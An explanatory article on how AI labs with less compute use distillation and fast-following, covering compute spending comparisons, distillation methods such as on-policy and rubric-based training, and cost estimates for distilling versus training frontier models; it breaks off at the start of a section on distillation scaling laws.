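# Distillation and fast-following as a substitute for frontier compute

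## What are distillation and fast-following, and why do labs short of compute use them?

Distillation is training one AI model on another model's outputs. Fast-following is reproducing a method or capability soon after another developer has shown that it works. Developers use both to build capable models without repeating all the research behind the best existing ones, and both appeal most to companies with far less compute than the leaders. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), but outsiders often have to estimate it from a company's spending on chips and cloud services.

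Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. The companies that build them are currently American, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their closest followers are mostly Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba.

### How developers make a language model

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values.

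Training starts with pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next token more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The resulting model has learned a lot of grammar, facts and computer code, but when a user asks a question, it tends to continue the text instead of answering.

Post-training turns it into something useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL works best where a computer can check the result, for instance by running code against tests. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, reports improving a model through post-training alone. According to its *Interim Results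 Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same design and size as GLM-5.2 and differs only in the amount of post-training. An extra month of it raised the rate at which the model finished real coding tasks by over 50%, on a test the company built itself.

A stronger model, rather than a person, can write the example answers for SFT, and this is the usual way to distill. Distillation can also happen earlier in training. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) recommends mixing model-written material into mid-training, a stage that some developers place between pretraining and post-training.

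Before a lab commits to a final training run, it tries out ideas at small and medium scale, generates data, and trains models that it never releases. This work takes up most of its research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs for released models. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Zhipu, over slightly different periods. Labs also pay for inference, which means running finished models for customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly equally between research and inference.

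If nine dollars in ten go to finding out what works, a competitor who already knows what works could in principle avoid much of that spending. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share on final runs and a smaller share on experiments, and they checked their data for this pattern. MiniMax fits the pattern, but Zhipu doesn't. MiniMax's higher share for final runs also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models. Excluding those models lowers the share to about 12%, though that probably overcorrects. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because they had only three companies to compare.

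OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their best models through an API, a paid interface that lets outside software send requests to a model and get text back. The model stays on its maker's computers. Other developers, including most of the Chinese ones, publish open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines.

### Copying behavior and copying know-how

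In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the model being trained is called the student. In a small example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes this project and several larger, more automated ones. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query, since the American model answers a hard question once and the Chinese team keeps the answer and trains on it.

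"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In the technique that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry much more information than the single token the teacher writes. A clearer name for this is full-distribution distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that nobody can do this through the leading models' APIs, because they do not expose the necessary information. Today, "distillation" almost always means training on the teacher's written outputs.

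SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, describes fast-following as a cycle in which a frontier lab pulls ahead with an advance, then other labs work out what the advance was, rebuild it in their own models and close the gap. They don't need any output from the leader's model to do this. The clearest example is the reasoning model, which writes out long step-by-step working before it answers. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in late 2024, and several other labs had their own within months.

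Distillation copies a model's behavior, while fast-following copies the know-how behind it, and a lab can do either without the other. A team that trains on o1's answers may end up with a model that solves similar problems without learning how OpenAI trained o1. A team that has learned the training method still has to train a model on its own chips and work through its own mistakes. The two overlap somewhat in practice. For example, engineers can study a model's outputs for clues to how its maker built it. A lab that is trying to catch up has good reason to do both.

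Every large developer distills. Anthropic writes that "frontier AI labs routinely distill their own models" to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation is just as common outside the big companies. Olmo 3's developers used millions of hours of donated and subsidized chip time to generate training data for the American open model with other models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, considers using any training data from a model you don't own to be arguably distillation.

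The dispute over distillation is about unauthorized distillation, which breaks the terms set by the developer of the teacher model. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Breaking such terms is not in itself a crime, and for years hardly anyone enforced them. Lambert recalls that American academics worried about the clauses in 2022 and 2023 but had largely stopped by late 2024, with no action taken against any small developer. The dispute became international when American companies and then the US government accused Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation on an industrial scale. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, while saying they were open to acting against conduct that amounts to theft of intellectual property. Developers also have a growing choice of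 teacher models that they can use without breaking such terms. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers.

### How large the compute gap is

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

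The claim rests on numbers that are not fully comparable. Epoch AI used press reports covering a full year for Anthropic, but company filings covering only nine months for MiniMax and six for Zhipu.

| Compute spending, 2025 ($ million) | Anthropic (full year) | MiniMax (nine months) | Zhipu (six months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Total | 6,800 | 180 | 192 |

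The raw totals give a ratio of 18 to 1. Scaling the two Chinese figures up to a full year lowers it to about 11 to 1, so "over ten times" is fair.

Later disclosures allow a rough check. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft share prospectus put its 2025 compute and infrastructure costs at $7.33 billion. Zhipu's entire research and development budget for the year, including salaries, was 3.18 billion yuan (about $440 million), according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's registered English name at the time. Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO* gives $253 million for MiniMax. Anthropic's costs were again between 10 and 11 times the two followers' combined budgets. The comparison includes the followers' research salaries and leaves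 out their spending on serving customers, but these two errors bias the ratio in opposite directions.

The same crude measure suggests that the gap has grown since. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Zhipu's research budget for the same six months was about $317 million, and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives $296.9 million, with most of the increase going to cloud services for training. Anthropic's expense therefore went from about 7 times the two labs' combined research spending to nearly 15 times in a year. Some of Anthropic's increase surely went to inference, since its revenue grew fourteenfold over the same year and serving customers takes chips that aren't used for research.

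The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese lab may have money but be unable to buy the chips it needs. An API gets around this because the teacher model runs on the American company's chips, and the lab pays by the token without committing to a data center. Lambert thinks it is far easier to get access to a "banned" API than to smuggle in tens of thousands of processors and set them up.

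Surprisingly little of the compute gap shows in the models' performance. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. A lab with a tenth of the compute might be expected to lag further, so something else is making up part of the difference.

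### Three ways to make up for a shortage

In an April essay, Epoch AI describes three options for a lab short of compute. The lab can invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than the leaders do, replicate the leaders' innovations (fast-following), or use the leaders' models, mainly by training on their outputs. Epoch thinks only invention offers a direct way past the frontier. The other two help a lab catch up, which puts it in a better position to get ahead later.

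Whether any of this narrows the gap depends on a condition that is easy to overlook: the method has to help the follower more than it helps the leader. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute. What matters for competition is the effective gap:

effective gap = compute gap × (leader's efficiency gain ÷ follower's efficiency gain)

If a new algorithm makes everyone's training three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in effective compute stays the same. If a method makes only the follower four times as efficient, the gap falls to 2.5 times.

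Invention does poorly by this standard. A shortage of compute does push labs to use it efficiently, and DeepSeek in particular has developed techniques that others adopted. But testing ideas takes compute, some ideas help more in larger training runs, and the biggest advances of recent years, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch suspects that invention, if anything, favors labs with more compute. It is less clear whom replication favors. Followers learn from the leading labs through publications, gossip and people changing jobs, but the leading labs also learn from followers, which is easier because followers tend to publish their methods and weights.

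Of the three, distillation seems to favor followers the most. Leaders also distill, but only from models they have already paid to develop, whereas a follower gets the benefit of a rival's experiments and training for the price of the tokens. Epoch guesses, and labels the guess as weak, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

That guess is contested from both sides. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The disagreement reflects an open question about how much compute distillation and fast-following replace. It is also unclear whether they can ever put a follower in the lead. Lambert points out that Anthropic's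 mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time a better model than the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus, which suggests that a student model need not stay behind its teacher.

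## How does one model learn from another's outputs?

What a student model can learn depends on how much access its developer has to the teacher. A lab that has the teacher's weights can compute the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, even in text that another model wrote. Through an API, a lab mostly gets finished text.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The original technique, full-distribution distillation, needs those probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress large image and speech models into smaller ones that cost less to run. A neural network that chooses among several options first computes a raw score for each one, called a logit. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

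pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, and T is the temperature. The temperature is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens. At a temperature of 2, these become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

The student trains on these softened probabilities as well as on the correct answer. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

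loss = (1 − a) × T² × H(teacher, student; both at temperature T) + a × H(correct answer, student; at temperature 1)

H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. It is large when the student (q) gives a low probability to options that have a high probability in the target (p). Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results when the weight a on the correct answer was small. A higher temperature weakens the first part's effect on the student's parameters, and the factor T² compensates for this. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1 again.

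The probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers are useful because they show what it treats as similar, which the correct label alone does not. A model classifying a photo of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but it will give "carrot" a far smaller one. Distillation raises the temperature to soften these probabilities because they can be one in a million or less, which would otherwise be too small to affect training.

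Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller network trained only on the correct answers made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. At first it answered "3" far too rarely, but after they corrected for that bias, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the large network had assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

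### What one sampled token reveals

For a language model, the options are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the student can make this comparison at every position in a text. Take the teacher above, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a student that currently gives the same three tokens 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(teacher‖student) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085 nats

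A nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms, and a divergence of zero means the two distributions are identical. Swapping teacher and student changes the divergence to about 0.092 nats. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that cross-entropy, the loss above, equals the teacher-to-student divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so reducing one reduces the other.

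Now suppose the developer sees only the token the teacher sampled. The table compares how a training step shifts the student's three logits, leaving out the overall step size.

| What the developer sees | How often | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three probabilities | always | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Teacher wrote token 1 | 70% | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Teacher wrote token 2 | 20% | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
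| Teacher wrote token 3 | 10% | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

The last three rows, weighted by how often they occur, average out to the first. In this sense, sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, as *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 research post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, puts it. But any single sample can be badly off, and three times out of ten it pushes the student away from the teacher's favorite token. Estimating the 0.2 to within about 0.02 would take around 400 samples at that position. A student normally sees each position once, so it needs a lot of text for the noise to average out.

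Sampled text can still work well. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compared the two approaches on machine translation. In one, the student matched the teacher's probabilities word by word. In the other, the teacher translated the whole training set and the student trained on those translations. Training on the translations worked better from English to German and about equally well from Thai to English, even though the teacher typically assigned only one or two percent of its total probability to a single output.

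### What an ordinary API returns

Some APIs return a few probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes an option to return the log-probability of each token in the model's answer, and OpenAI has let developers request up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. A vocabulary often contains more than 100,000 tokens, so this is a small part of the distribution. The page warns that support differs for newer reasoning models. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message developers can expect from many GPT-5 models, which says that reasoning models don't support the option. Anthropic offers a compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's API, but the Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

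A full set of probabilities would also be hard to use if the two models split text into tokens differently, because the student would have no matching tokens to compare. So a developer who wants to learn from GPT or Claude usually has to work with text. This leaves four uses for the teacher: writing example answers, grading the student's answers, writing practice tasks, and cleaning up the developer's existing data.

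### Training on the teacher's answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is still the default method. A developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher model, discards the bad answers and trains the student model to predict the rest token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, the sum of −ln q over the tokens of the teacher's answer, where q is the probability the student assigns to each token.

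According to *Lecture 7*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, these datasets grew from 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in Stanford's Alpaca (2023) to 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens in OpenThoughts 3 (2025). The average rose from roughly 200 tokens per prompt to more than 8,000, mainly because OpenThoughts contains reasoning traces. A student trained only on the answer to a math problem, such as "21", gets practice at producing that answer. Including the working gives it practice at each step, and some of those steps will be useful in other problems.

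In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that data from the leading models would be very hard to train on without the reasoning traces, which is one reason developers now hide them. Lambert also thinks that getting good prompts is often the hardest part, harder than getting the answers.

Filtering can make the dataset better than the teacher's typical output. In rejection sampling, the developer asks for several answers to each problem and trains the student only on those that pass a check, such as a known solution or a set of software tests. If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. A check on the final answer will still let through some correct answers that the teacher reached by bad reasoning. Filtering also helps prevent model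 collapse, in which models that train repeatedly on model-written text lose variety and amplify small errors. Lambert's textbook associates collapse mostly with unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model, and says that strong filters, varied teachers and some human data largely avoid it.

Using the strongest available model as the teacher often fails. Lambert reports that the developers of OpenThoughts and Olmo 3 had a very hard time updating their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one. Nobody seems to have a good general explanation for this, but it makes access to the best model less useful for SFT than you would expect from its benchmark scores.

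### Grading, writing tasks and cleaning data

The teacher can also judge answers that the student wrote. In the simplest version, the teacher sees two answers and picks the better one. In a more detailed version, it grades an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. These judgments allow RL to be used on tasks that a program can't check, such as writing a report.

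*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a detailed rubric helps. The problem is to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the expression is always odd. One attempt factored the expression correctly but didn't prove the general case, and another invented a derivation and guessed 337. The grader gave them 0.70 and 0.55 when it used a single overall score. Under a rubric with five criteria and a total weight of 22, the first attempt earned 17 and the second earned 5, for scores of 0.77 and 0.23. The larger difference gives RL a clearer signal about which attempt to reinforce.

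AI graders are cheap and consistent, but Lambert's textbook describes their judgments as more biased, though less noisy, than human ones, so a student model may learn its grader's biases. An RL run also produces so many attempts that Lambert thinks followers can't afford to have the strongest models grade them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used Claude for rubric-based grading, but Interconnects considered it extremely unlikely that this was part of a live RL run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. A follower could more plausibly use a limited number of judgments to train an in-house grader.

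The teacher can write practice tasks for the student, either by using a few existing problems to produce new ones or by making old ones harder. For an agentic task, it can also create the environment the student works in, such as a broken program and the tests that a repair has to pass. The student then trains on these tasks with RL and may never see a solution from the teacher.

Data cleaning involves even less imitation. The teacher sorts, corrects, labels or rewrites material the developer already owns, which uses many of the teacher's tokens to produce a few good ones. Interconnects describes most distillation as rather benign work of this sort and adds that many different APIs can do it, though one tends to be best. If so, the number of tokens a lab bought from a teacher is a poor measure of how much of the teacher's skill the student acquired.

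### On-policy distillation

A student trained by SFT on a teacher's answers is trained only on situations that the teacher got into. When the student writes on its own, it will sooner or later make a mistake that the teacher wouldn't have made and have to continue from a passage unlike anything in its training, which makes the next mistake more likely. In a classic analysis of learning by imitation, the bound on the total error grows with the square of the length of the task, so doubling the length can quadruple the error. With feedback on the learner's own attempts, the bound can grow only in proportion to the length. Lambert's textbook treats this as an analogy for language models, since the assumptions don't carry over exactly.

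On-policy distillation provides this feedback. As Thinking Machines implemented it, the method has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes how probable each token would have been if the teacher had been writing at that point. It generates no text, so a single pass is enough.
3. Each token gets a reward of ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
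4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. The updated student then writes new answers.

In the three-token example, the student gets a reward of about +0.34 for writing the first token, −0.41 for the second and −0.69 for the third. It writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so its average reward is −0.092. This is the negative of the student-to-teacher divergence from earlier, so raising the average reward brings the student closer to the teacher.

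Thinking Machines shows this working on a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher's probabilities penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of thought. They did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. Ordinary RL would have done roughly the opposite, giving one bad score to the whole attempt with no indication of where it went wrong. This detailed feedback makes the method efficient. In figures from Alibaba's Qwen team that Thinking Machines cites, on-policy distillation took a small model to 74.4% on a set of competition math problems, while RL from a similar starting point reached 67.6% and used ten times as many chip hours. (The comparison leaves out the cost of creating the teacher.)

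The two directions of the KL divergence have different effects when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Forward KL, from teacher to student, averages over what the teacher would write, so it penalizes the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL averages over what the student would write, so it penalizes the student for writing things the teacher considers unlikely. For example, suppose a teacher gives 49% each to two good continuations and 2% to a bad one, and the student can only spread its probability evenly over all three or put 96% on one good continuation and 2% on each of the others. Forward KL is lower for the even spread (0.32 against 1.24), even though the student would then write the bad continuation a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower when the student concentrates on one good continuation (0.58 against 0.68).

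Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, argued for reverse KL because a small model can't reproduce everything a large one might write and does better to get the main possibilities right. Reverse KL makes the student's output less varied. It can also remain low when the student matches the teacher poorly on less likely tokens, as *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out. Either direction of KL can be used on text written by the teacher or the student. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, tried several divergences on text written by the student and found that the best one depended on the task. Training on the student's own text improved small models by roughly twice as much as older forms of distillation.

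### Why the teacher is usually open-weight or in-house

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text written by the student. Even where OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities, they cover only the model's own answer, so they can't be used for this. The two models also generally need to share a vocabulary. A developer can meet both conditions with an open-weight teacher or one of its own models.

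Many developers do the latter. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi used RL to train separate specialists in areas such as math and coding, then had a single student write answers while the relevant specialist scored each token. The student matched or exceeded the best specialist in most areas. Lambert's textbook lists Qwen3, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models whose makers used new forms of teacher-student distillation. The word "distillation" in a Chinese lab's technical report is therefore not evidence that the lab trained on an American model. The same method works for agentic tasks, in which the student uses tools. *SAIL* (2026) leaves the tools' output out of the loss so that only the student's own tokens count. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match some of the teacher's hidden states,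 as *Latent-MOPD* (2026) does. Hidden states are the internal numbers from which a model computes its probabilities.

Researchers have looked for ways to get similar benefits from text alone. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat and trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell them apart from the student's answers. The student's reward was the discriminator's score, and the discriminator kept learning as the student improved. The method raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only from 50.0 to 52.1 on an automatic test of chat quality, though that was enough to put it slightly above its teacher's 51.7. When Hong and colleagues tried the same method on competition math, with a smaller student and a newer GPT teacher, the score rose only from 24% to 28%.

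Their own method did much better, reaching 65%. It has the teacher compare its answers with the student's latest attempts, write a rubric based on the differences, and use it to grade each attempt. A second test used an open-weight teacher, which allowed a direct comparison with on-policy distillation from the teacher's probabilities. The rubrics closed 74% of the gap between student and teacher, compared with 42% for the probabilities. One likely reason is that a teacher's probabilities partly measure whether an answer sounds like the teacher. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the rubric scored the correct one higher about 90% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities favored it only 35% of the time.

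So on-policy learning from a closed model is possible, at least in math and with a small student, but the teacher has to write rubrics and grade attempts throughout the training run. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) similarly criticizes the expense of methods that repeatedly ask the teacher for scores. The discriminator avoids this by reusing answers that the developer collected once.

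| Technique | Access to the teacher | What the student gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching hidden states | Weights | The teacher's internal representations |
| Full-distribution distillation | Probabilities for every possible next token | How the teacher ranks all the alternatives |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for tokens the student wrote | Token-by-token correction of its own attempts |
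| SFT on sampled answers | Text, ideally with reasoning traces | Worked solutions, along with the teacher's style |
| Grading | Text, often throughout training | The teacher's standards for a good answer |
| Writing practice tasks | Text | Problems to practice on |
| Cleaning data | Text | Better training material |

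## What does distilling a frontier model cost compared with training one?

Fine-tuning a student on a frontier model's answers takes roughly 1% of the compute used to train a model like DeepSeek-R1, and often less. The saving in dollars is much smaller, because the answers cost far more than the fine-tuning. Both comparisons exclude the student's own pretraining, the experiments, and the reinforcement learning that usually follows.

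### Counting the tokens

The best-documented case is DeepSeek's. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model, along with six smaller models. It made the smaller ones by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on examples from its own larger models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the set contained 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, which makes about 4.3 billion tokens. Math and code account for 92% of them. DeepSeek trained each smaller model on the full set two or three times, or 9 to 13 billion tokens in total.

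Other SFT sets are larger, though not all of their text comes from a stronger model. Olmo 3 was trained for two passes over a set of about 20 billion tokens. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained on about 167 billion tokens, in three passes over a set of about 56 billion. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) was trained on 330 billion SFT tokens.

The only public figure for the Chinese labs' use of Claude is a count of exchanges. Anthropic reported over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 13 million by MiniMax. Lambert, in Interconnects, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. That total depends heavily on the assumed length. It would be 88 billion at 5,355 tokens per exchange, the average in DeepSeek's set, and 23 billion at 1,420, the average for the general-purpose examples in that set.

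Agentic work makes the count even less certain. An agent typically resends its task history to the model at every step, so the API receives the same tokens repeatedly. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), AI agents doing biology research used 75.1 billion tokens through DeepSeek's API. Only 1.41 billion were uncached, meaning the API had not stored them from an earlier request. If Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens include repeated history, the amount of new text could be a small fraction of the estimate.

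A lab can also use fewer examples by training on the same ones many times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training runs with the same number of updates. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained once on 51,200 reasoning examples answered 13% of a set of hard science questions correctly. With 3,200 examples, a sixteenth as many, each repeated sixteen times, it answered 40% correctly. Most of the improvement came from finishing 99% of its answers instead of 31%, and the finished answers were about equally accurate in both cases.

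### From tokens to dollars and FLOP

If the teacher's API charged $15 per million output tokens, DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $65,000, and Lambert's 150 to 400 billion would cost $2.3 million to $6 million.

This estimate treats every token as output, which probably overstates the bill. Input tokens usually cost less, and cached ones far less. The biology project's DeepSeek usage came to about $3,300 at list prices, or roughly 4 cents per million tokens, although DeepSeek is also a cheap provider. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out answers that a lab pays for and then discards, which understates the bill. For some coding problems, Olmo 3's developers generated up to 16 answers each and kept only the ones that passed tests.

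For the compute needed to train the student, engineers use a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to process a token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. Training takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so only the active ones count. R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion for each token.

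Training a student with 32 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹), or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the student takes about 0.5% as much compute. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other token counts, assuming one pass through the text.

| Text | Tokens (billion) | Price at $15 per million | FLOP to train the student | Share of R1's compute |
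| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's R1 examples | 4.3 | $65,000 | 8 × 10²⁰ | 0.02% |
| Olmo 3's SFT set | 20 | $300,000 | 4 × 10²¹ | 0.1% |
| A round number | 100 | $1.5 million | 2 × 10²² | 0.5% |
| Claude traffic, low estimate | 150 | $2.3 million | 3 × 10²² | 0.7% |
| Claude traffic, high estimate | 400 | $6 million | 8 × 10²² | 1.9% |

The FLOP figures understate the cost of distillation. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved when it pretrained V3, the model R1 is built on, 2 × 10²² FLOP takes about 16,000 chip hours, or $31,000 at $2 an hour. The 100 billion tokens cost $1.5 million, nearly fifty times as much.

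The API price covers the cost of running the teacher, plus a margin that helps its developer recover research costs. DeepSeek avoided that margin by using its own models. It used about 5,000 chip hours, or $10,000, to create its SFT data, a little over $2 per million tokens kept.

Still, a few million dollars is not much for the companies involved. The high estimate of $6 million is about 2% of MiniMax's 2025 research and development budget and 0.15% of what Anthropic spent on research compute that year.

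### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's best-known cost figure, $5.6 million, is for training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip hours for pretraining, 119,000 for training the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip hour, the total is $5.576 million.

The number is believable for what it covers. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule above gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas and got a similar 2.9 × 10²⁴. It predicted 2.5 million chip hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

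DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on model designs, algorithms and data. The figure also covers only chip time, so it omits salaries, and it uses a rental price instead of the cost of buying a cluster of 2,048 chips.

R1 added $294,000. Of this, $82,000 went to R1 itself, $10,000 to the SFT data and $202,000 to R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through RL alone. The $294,000 excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

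So comparing the $5.6 million for V3's main run with an American lab's yearly budget is misleading. If that run took up a share of research compute spending similar to those Denain and Wu estimate (9.6% to 22.6%), DeepSeek would have spent $25 million to $58 million on compute in total. DeepSeek's real share isn't public, so this only gives a sense of scale. On these numbers, buying 100 billion tokens and fine-tuning on them costs about a quarter as much as V3's main run, but only 3% to 6% as much as the research and training together.

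### The rest of the follower's bill

The student needs a pretrained model to start from. DeepSeek built its six students on models that Alibaba and Meta had already trained, but a lab that wants its own base model has to train it. Olmo 3's larger base model has 32 billion parameters, and pretraining it on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 10²⁴ FLOP, more than fifty times as much as fine-tuning the same model on 100 billion tokens.

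*Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually complete account of the rest. The developers needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip hour. Pretraining and related stages took 47 days and post-training took 9. For SFT, they trained four versions with different learning rates, which control how much each update changes the model. Each version used 256 chips for 36 hours, and the final model blended two of them. The four runs together cost about $74,000, whereas counting only one successful run would have given $18,000.

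RL cost more than SFT. The first RL runs took about five days, including at least one lost to instability. The developers later continued the best run for 21 days on 224 chips, which comes to about $226,000, or three times the cost of all four SFT runs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $0.53 million for the RL stage of MiniMax-M1. A lab can't buy RL training from a teacher's API, because the student has to make its own attempts.

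Even the $2.75 million excludes most of the research. The team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the larger one. The figure also excludes the chip time spent generating text with other models, which Lambert puts at millions of chip-hours. The 56 days of training took 1.4 million. The two aren't directly comparable because the machines were different, but generating the data may well have taken more chip time than training the model.

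Some of the text also turns out to be useless, and a lab often has to generate it and train on it to find out. For example, Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned their reasoning model further on answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and the model got worse.

### When distillation beats ordinary pretraining

Distillation can also take place during pretraining, which uses most of the compute. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) worked out when full-distribution distillation at this stage saves compute. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted formulas to the results.

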